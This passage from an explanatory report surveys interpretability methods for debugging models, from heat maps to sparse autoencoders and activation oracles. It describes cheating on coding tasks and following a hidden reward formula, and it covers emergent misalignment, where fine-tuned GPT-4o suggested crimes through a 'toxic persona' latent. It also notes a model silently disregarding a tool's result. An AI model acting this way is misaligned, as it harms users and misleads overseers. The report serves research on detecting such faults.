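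They also used a second mask, which gave more weight to the parts of the background that a method highlights when there is no animal in the picture. All the methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the variance method went from nearly the worst score to the best. Scoring with this mask partly compares a method with itself, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. Together, the results still support the conclusion that most attribution methods will highlight a spurious background if the network depends on it.

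The methods did much worse on wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, so that some dogs were labelled as birds. They compared the maps for mislabelled photographs with maps for the same photographs from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could not tell from the map which labels were wrong. This isn't very surprising, because an attribution shows which part of the image the network used, and a network can use the dog's head to predict either "dog" or "bird".

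Inputs of the wrong kind were also hard to detect. The researchers gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on clothes and to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on everyday photographs. For the plain gradient, the maps from the unsuitable networks had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.70 with those from the right one. But the rank correlation between the pixel scores was practically zero. The maps looked alike because they all followed the outline of the shirt or shoe, although they agreed on almost nothing about which pixels mattered. (The methods that had failed the randomisation tests also failed to detect weights that someone had reset after training.)

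### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The researchers had planted faults in some of the models. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with the model's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell.

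People firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected the model whose last layer had been reset and the one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. But they gave the wrong predictions as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Developers who can recognize the breeds can tell from the predictions alone that something is wrong.

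The model that relied on backgrounds is a more interesting test, because the photographs people saw had the same backgrounds as the training data, so the predictions gave them little reason for doubt. With gradient maps, the average rating was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the faulty one. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.98, and with integrated gradients they were 2.81 and 3.05. Two of the three methods seem to have helped quite a lot, and the third did not help. Most people also said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected. Adebayo and colleagues are more pessimistic, and stress that some participants still recommended the faulty model.

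The researchers concede that using dog breeds may have made the labels too easy to check. People who can't judge the predictions themselves might rely more on the maps, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would use the maps well.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In the 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues knew which fault to look for when they scored the maps. Their 2022 study concerns an engineer who receives a finished model for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They planted three kinds of signal in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class.

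They tested whether a model had the fault by adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to another class. They counted the model as faulty if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the signal, and as sound if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every class and signal. Developers can run the same test on their own models once they have a particular signal to check.

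When the model relied on a tag in the image, the maps' similarity to a perfect map, which highlights only the tag, was 0.47 to 0.88. For the blur, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.35. A blur has no obvious outline, and a developer who saw a faintly highlighted background would have to guess that the model was relying on its sharpness. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues also found attribution methods ineffective for signals that people can't readily see.

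The maps also raised false alarms. For dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps from faulty models had a similarity of 0.71 to the perfect map, while those from sound models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.76. So a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model used it. For other methods and images, maps from faulty models usually scored higher than maps from sound ones, as they should, but never by more than 0.21.

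An engineer who suspects nothing may also be looking at images without the tag. On such images, the maps of faulty and sound models were often only weakly similar, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. The engineer can't use this difference as a clue without a sound model to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag can't point to the tag.

A study with 200 participants compared people who had been told about possible spurious signals with people who had not. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. A third group saw results from TCAV, which needs a collection of example images for a concept such as "hospital tag". TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, and then measures how much a class score changes along it. A control group saw only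 the predictions. These are the median ratings on the same five-point scale:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about the signals and who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. TCAV had an advantage because the researchers had already chosen the tag as one of the concepts to test, so participants could read its score off a chart. People who hadn't been told anything were slightly more doubtful of the faulty model if they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, but their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, which means they were unsure, not that they had found the tag.

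Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject, so experienced developers may well do better.

### Which explanations should a developer read?

Nobody can read an explanation for every example, and a fault may appear in only a few. Idahl and colleagues show how easily such a fault can be missed. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews, leaving the word only in positive ones, and trained a language model on the rest. On ordinary test reviews containing "movie", the model was right 47.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Integrated gradients clearly highlighted the word.

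But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews showed the fault. If a developer reads $n$ explanations chosen at random, and a share $p$ of them show the fault, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 3.3%, a developer who looks at ten explanations has about a 29% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and would have to look at 69 to reach 90%. The developer would also need to see it several times, because one highlighted "movie" would hardly worry anyone. The horse tag was much easier to find. It was on about 20% of the horse pictures, so ten heat maps of horses would have an 89% chance of including at least one tag.

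Idahl and colleagues criticise most earlier experiments for skipping this problem, since participants saw only examples with the fault, or examples chosen by researchers who knew where it was. The husky experiment had this weakness. Such experiments measure whether people recognise a fault when shown examples of it, so the results are likely to overestimate how useful explanations are in ordinary work.

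For text, Ribeiro and colleagues propose choosing the examples by their explanations. Their method, submodular pick, first runs LIME on every example and then gives each word $j$ an importance,

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of example $i$. It then picks examples one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose "movie" has the same weight in 33 explanations as some rarer word has in one. It then counts for $\sqrt{33}$, or about 5.7 times as much, so a review containing it is likely to be among the early picks. In the newsgroup experiment, people chose the better model more often with examples picked this way than with random ones.

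Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. SpRAy avoids this problem by comparing entire heat maps. Idahl and colleagues consider this kind of summary a promising way to make explanations more useful for debugging.

### How developers use the tools at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, but studies by Kaur et al. and Roy et al. found that data scientists have trouble too. A developer who misreads a chart, or has two that conflict, can explain away the clue that would have led them to the fault.

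Other studies cited in Adebayo and colleagues' two papers had similar results. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier somewhat, but were of limited use for predicting its output on a new image. In a large study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. If that holds for debugging, a developer should look at similar images first, because they are easier to understand and can't be unfaithful in the way a heat map can.

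### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Explanations by inputs work fairly well for confirming a suspicion about something visible, because the developer knows what to look for and doesn't have to search through thousands of maps. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and computing the attribution for the associated class. If a tag is more common on X-rays of young children, a map for a different age group, or for an X-ray without a tag, may not reveal that the model uses the tag. Because of the false alarms, the developer should still confirm the result by editing the image.

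But a developer who already suspects the tag could make the edit without the map. The map would then add little, except perhaps to show where the signal is or which other regions to edit. DeGrave and colleagues used it to choose another region to edit when they tested the collarbones.

To find a fault, a developer has to come across an example that shows it, notice what is highlighted, and recognise it as wrong. This happened with the horse tag, which was common, easy to see and obviously irrelevant. It didn't happen with the padding until the researchers grouped the maps, and it probably wouldn't happen with a blur. People do better when they get a hint, much as a red warning helped people notice the unusual apartments in the house-price experiments.

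One way around this is to test for common faults even without a particular reason to suspect them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in any of three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map would not show these differences well, because sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image.

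These detectors examine the data, so they show what a model could exploit, not what a given model has learned. They can also run before anyone trains a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends thorough checks at that stage, and names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models. A checklist will still miss faults that nobody thought to include. Grouping the explanations of a whole dataset has worked best so far for finding those faults, but the evidence is mainly one example, a blue strip at the edge of some aeroplane photographs.

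## How do developers examine the inside of a language model?

A heat map can only highlight parts of the input. If a language model infers something that its prompt never mentions, such as which state a city is in, scores for the words of the prompt won't reveal it, but the model's activations might. Developers can record these activations, which form a row of numbers for each token, after any layer of a transformer and try to find out what information they contain. This is hard because a row often has several thousand numbers, and most have no obvious meaning on their own.

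### Reading a chosen property with a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose developers want to know whether a model registers that a passage is in Spanish. They run the model on 500 Spanish passages and 500 others, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and train a formula to tell the two groups apart:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

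Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. If there were just three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5, the sum would be 0.6 and the probability of Spanish about 65%.

If the probe does well on held-out passages, the activations contain something that separates the Spanish passages from the others, but it may not be the language. If most of the Spanish passages were about football, the probe could have learned to detect football, so developers need to vary the topics.

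Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. For example, one activation might be 1 for Spanish passages and 0 for all others, while every later weight on it is zero. A probe could use this activation to identify Spanish passages without error, but the activation would have no effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a property, developers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

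### Ablation and activation patching

The crudest change is ablation, which removes part of the network by setting its activations to zero. If those activations are rarely zero, the rest of the network may behave strangely. Researchers often use the part's average activation instead, as Gao and colleagues did when they pruned their sparse models.

Activation patching is more specific because it copies activations from one run of the model into another. Arora and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". They measure the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". As a made-up example, suppose this difference is 3 for the plural prompt and −2 for the singular one. A developer runs the plural prompt again, but gives one neuron the activation it had in the singular run. If the difference falls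 from 3 to 1, the neuron accounts for

$$\frac{3 - 1}{3 - (-2)} = 40\%$$

of the gap between the two prompts. If it falls only to 2.9, the neuron accounts for 2% and probably isn't worth studying.

Patching finds only neurons that contribute to the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts. Both prompts need a verb, so patching won't find the neurons that make the model produce one. It can also miss redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons both record the plural and the next layer uses whichever activation is larger. Patching either neuron alone wouldn't change the answer, even though the answer depends on the pair.

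### Reading and swapping words

A probe requires developers to choose a property and collect labelled passages. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that requires neither. Their Jacobian lens estimates how the activations at one layer affect the words that the model produces, immediately or later in the text. It averages a derivative over a thousand prompts:

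$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that such activations tend to make the model produce across many contexts, whether or not it produces them this time. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the final step directly. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens is less reliable in earlier layers.

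One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped only "spider" with "ant" in the activations. The lens gives each token a direction in the activations. For example, if the activations measure 3.0 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", and the two directions are at right angles, the swap changes these values to 0.5 and 3.0 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

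On 50 prompts of this kind, the answer followed the swapped word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The spider swap took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number. This is evidence against another explanation, that the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction and the swap changes the answer without any reasoning in between.

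The same swaps gave the best evidence that a property can be readable in a model's activations without the model using it for a particular task. The researchers gave Claude eight passages and set several tasks on each. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A developer could therefore find "Spanish" in the activations and overwrite it without stopping the model from writing in Spanish.

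A developer also cannot conclude that the model lacks information just because a word is missing from the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the length of a line.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that many processes in the brain share a small store of information. Developers can use the lens without accepting the comparison to the brain. A published explainer, *J-Space*, includes a small example on an open model for developers who want to try the lens outside Anthropic.

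Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping in another concept's lens part moved that concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A method that captures 90% of the variance in a model's activations could therefore miss the part that determines which concept appears in the model's output.

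### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of concepts, including ones that nobody thought to test and that have no single-token name. If superposition is right and concepts have overlapping directions in the activations, the SAE is meant to recover those directions. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

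The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list of latents, $f$. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of $x$ by multiplying each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adding up the results. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), there are typically 16,384 to 262,144 latents, and usually fewer than 1% are active for a given input.

In its standard form, the loss that training minimises is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents:

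$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A small example shows the penalty's effect. Suppose a model has two activations, $x = (1.2,\ 1.6)$, and an SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and constants of zero. The SAE can rebuild $x$ perfectly either by setting the first latent to 1.2 and the second to 1.6, or by setting only the third to 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. If the third direction corresponds to a concept, a developer now sees one active latent instead of two numbers that mean little separately.

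Developers have to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, many latents are active at once and the list is hard to read. If it is too large, the SAE leaves out real information because doing so lowers the penalty. Developers also have to fix the length of the decoder directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions very long.

### How latents get their labels

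Training does not label the latents. To label one, a person or a language model looks at passages that activate it strongly and describes what they have in common. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a latent active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is labeled "mathematics", and one active on "freind" and "adress" is labeled "typos".

People can't practically read examples for each of 16,384 latents, so language models usually write and score the labels, as they do for neurons. There is no correct label to compare with, and a bad score doesn't show what went wrong. The latent may have no consistent meaning, or it may have one that the language model overlooked, such as a word ending shared by passages that also share a topic.

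Developers can't see some faults by examining each latent separately. An SAE can split one concept arbitrarily, so that one latent covers some mathematical terms and another covers the rest, and a developer could reasonably label both "mathematics". A latent can also track a concept but fail to activate on arbitrary exceptions, which activate a different latent instead. A developer who ablates a "mathematics" latent and finds that the model can still do algebra may wrongly conclude that the latent was irrelevant.

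Kim and colleagues propose getting explanations of latents from three language models and comparing them under three scoring methods. They treat agreement as a sign of reliability and use disagreement to choose which latents a person should check. This is sensible, though they recognise that the models may agree because they share the same biases. A developer who needs only a few latents for one bug is probably safer reading the passages that activate them than relying on any explanation.

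### Estimating a latent's effect on an output

A label describes when a latent is active, not what it does to the output. Ablating each latent in turn would answer the second question, but with 16,384 latents that takes 16,384 runs for one layer. Developers can instead estimate all the effects from a single backward pass, which gives the gradient of an output score $m$ with respect to the activations $x$. To first order, latent $i$ contributes

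$$f_i \,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big),$$

where $f_i$ is its activation and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. In the example above, the third latent has an activation of 2.0 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the gradient of the score for "Austin" is (0.5, 0). The dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.3, and the latent contributes 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. Removing it should lower the score for "Austin" by about 0.6.

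This estimate is gradient times input, applied to latents instead of pixels, and it can be just as inaccurate when the true effect levels off. It is most useful for choosing which latents to ablate. If ablating a latent lowers the score by only 0.1 when the estimate was larger, the developer should trust the measured result.

### Tracing an answer through the layers

Scores like these show which latents affected the answer, but not what activated those latents. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025 to trace the steps between the prompt and the answer.

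The researchers first train a replacement model that uses transcoders in place of neurons. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the output of a layer's neurons instead of reconstructing their input. In Anthropic's version, a latent can contribute to several later layers. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers then hold some of the original model's values fixed, including the weights that determine which earlier tokens each attention head copies from.

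The transcoders are imperfect, so the researchers add error terms to correct their outputs. If the neurons in one layer add 5.0 to an activation and the replacement adds only 4.2, the error term is 0.8. With these terms, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. The effect of one latent on another is now its activation times a fixed number, and the effects add up. If a latent for Texas has an activation of 3 and the fixed number is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the input of a later latent that promotes "Austin".

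The graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the output, and the researchers remove the weakest connections. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, while latents active on the word "capital" led to others that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas latents and the capital-name latents raised the score for "Austin". The model had evidently identified the state as a step towards the answer, although a memorised answer would have produced the same output.

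An error term has no label, and nothing earlier in the graph explains it, so a developer who traces an output back to a large one can't trace it any further. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head copied from one token and not another, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method will therefore probably fail for a developer with one puzzling output, though the failure rate on ordinary bugs could be quite different from the rate on prompts that researchers chose.

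### Tracing circuits in ordinary neurons

Researchers built these extra networks because they thought that circuits made of ordinary neurons would be too large to read. Arora and colleagues tested this on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They ranked the neurons and the SAE latents of Llama 3.1 8B by attribution and kept the top ones as a circuit. They then set everything else to its average activation and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

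$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. If $m$ is 3.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything averaged out and 2.75 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, averaging out only the circuit. If the circuit is complete, this should lower $m$ nearly as much as averaging out everything.

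Two changes made the neuron circuits about as small as the SAE ones. The first was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the output of each neuron layer, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to replace integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes and still gave noisy results, with a better attribution method that needs only one. The new method fixes each nonlinear step at its current value, much as an attribution graph does, and multiplies each neuron's activation by the resulting gradient. This led to the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier.

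Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with latents in a different model, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of 50 such questions.

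The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose how strongly to change each group, so the diagram partly reflects their choices. Changing the group for the word "state" did not alter the top answer. The advantage of neurons for developers is that they are part of the model, so there are no error terms and no second network to train first. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

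### Asking another language model

With all of these methods, a person has to assemble an explanation from words, latents or neurons. Researchers have recently trained language models to do this themselves. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about that model's activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activations $h$ get an addition from the recorded activations $v$, scaled to the same length:

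$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions the model had been following, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required giving the words just before or after the recorded ones. Training took only ten hours on one graphics processor for an eight-billion-parameter model.

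To test the oracles, the researchers used 20 models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle received a model's activations from a prompt that didn't contain the word, and had to name the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. Nobody trained the oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

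Developers can also give an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This was typically enough to identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated. This may be the most practical use of an oracle for a developer whose model changed after an update.

A correct answer from an oracle doesn't prove that it read anything from the activations beyond the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method of this type on questions such as which currency a country uses. With access to the activations, the method got 64% right in a Llama model, and the same model also got 64% when given only the original text and the question. In a second model, the method got 61% and the text alone got 68%. Much of the prompt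 can be reconstructed from the activations, so the describing model can recover the country's name and supply the currency from its own memory. When Li and colleagues gave the describing model and the model being described different knowledge, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew.

The secret-word test is less open to this objection, because the word was nowhere in the prompt and the oracle came from a model that had never learned the secret. The oracles did worse on another test designed to rule out guessing. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without training. They were getting some information from the activations,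 but any single answer was far too unreliable to depend on.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can itself suggest an answer. If a developer asks an oracle whether the model thinks it is being tested, the oracle has something to build a guess on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of the model together. A verbaliser turns the activations for one token into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activations from those paragraphs alone. The loss is the average squared error,

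$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the verbaliser's text and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. This has the structure of a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the latents.

Before this training, both copies learn from summaries written by another language model. Without that step, some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. Training on the summaries alone brings the share of variance explained to 30–40%, and the joint training raises it to 60–80%. The remaining error is then 20–40% of the error from always guessing the average activations.

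The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. They paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The information therefore seems to be in the meaning of the words.

The method requires a lot of computation. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million tokens. More importantly, the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it rewards true statements only to the extent that they improve the reconstruction.

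### Catching an invented description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, and that more training did not reduce that rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

Developers can catch mistakes like this by comparing the description with the prompt. When the researchers did this for many passages, they found that claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. Developers can also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual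 claim was true.

These patterns come from claims about the text, which a developer can read anyway. Nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for the interesting claims, which are about what the model is planning or assuming. Li and colleagues' result suggests that giving the prompt to a language model without any activations is an easy first control. If that model makes the same claim, the description adds little evidence about what the original model computed.

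A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, as though the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at that token. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

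Adding "mouse" to the activations might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often, a larger effect than a random change of the same kind produced. Because the edit didn't name any number, the result is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

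Developers can also check a description with a different method. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the latents for the tool's 492. A developer could test the explanation directly by suppressing those early latents and checking whether the model then reports 492.

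## What has internal examination found, and do simpler methods find it too?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used these tools to investigate misbehaving models and have published some of the results. Usually someone had already noticed the behaviour in the model's outputs, and the developers examined the model's internals to find the cause. How much this added depends on what they could have learned from simpler methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, asking it questions or searching its training data.

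### A villain behind bad car advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The training examples were about cars, so reading them would not have explained why the model suggested crimes.

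Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the explanation with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million latents. They put 44 open-ended questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, and tested the top 1,000 by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations at every token:

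$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the latent and a negative one weakens it. Ranking the latents first saves a lot of computation. With one answer per question, steering with 1,000 latents requires generating 44,000 answers, and steering with all of them would require more than 92 million.

The latent with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the bad advice, a grading model classified 57% of the answers as misaligned (showing malice or promoting something illegal or unethical). When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misaligned answers became rarer, and almost disappeared from the model fine-tuned on insecure code, but not from the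 one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

An effect in both directions is good evidence that the latent is part of the cause, though probably not all of it. Nine other latents, many of them related to sarcasm, also changed the behaviour, and steering with any single latent produced a different mix of misbehaviour than fine-tuning did. Steering is also crude, and at the strengths needed to produce misaligned answers, some answers were incoherent or ended abruptly.

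Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its initial training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous advice about brakes, so strengthening the model's imitation of a villain lowers the loss on the bad examples. The model would then also give bad advice on other subjects, such as how to make money.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, covers the latents whose activation fell most during fine-tuning. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the fine-tuned models. Weakening latents of this kind in the original model did much less to make it misbehave. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened the assistant persona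 as well as strengthening the villain persona, and a developer who examined only the latents that increased would have missed the change to the assistant persona.

### Was the autoencoder necessary?

Some of this was visible without an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. In a small percentage of cases, its reasoning then mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". A developer who read enough of this text would have reached much the same hypothesis. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, so the developers had less evidence to work with for that model.

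The repair did not depend on the latent either, since anyone who knew that the training data was bad could have tried it. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above normal after several hundred examples.

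The latent was more useful as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

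In these tests the researchers already knew which latent to watch. To see whether a developer could have found it without knowing that, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone could read descriptions of 100 latents in an afternoon, but they would have to recognise those four as a problem, and the researchers did not test whether anyone would.

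### Ranking latents by their effect on an answer

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) try to fix two weaknesses of choosing latents by how much their activation increased. A latent can become much more active without affecting the behaviour, so the top 1,000 may leave out the ones that do affect it. The method also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without, and a developer may have only the faulty one.

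They therefore rank the latents by attribution. They take a prompt to which the faulty model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimate how much each latent contributed to the probability of each answer:

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations on the prompt, $\bar a$ for their average over many prompts, $d_i$ for the latent's direction, and $g$ for the gradient of the answer's loss. The loss is low when the answer is likely. The researchers average the result over the prompt's tokens and subtract the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one.

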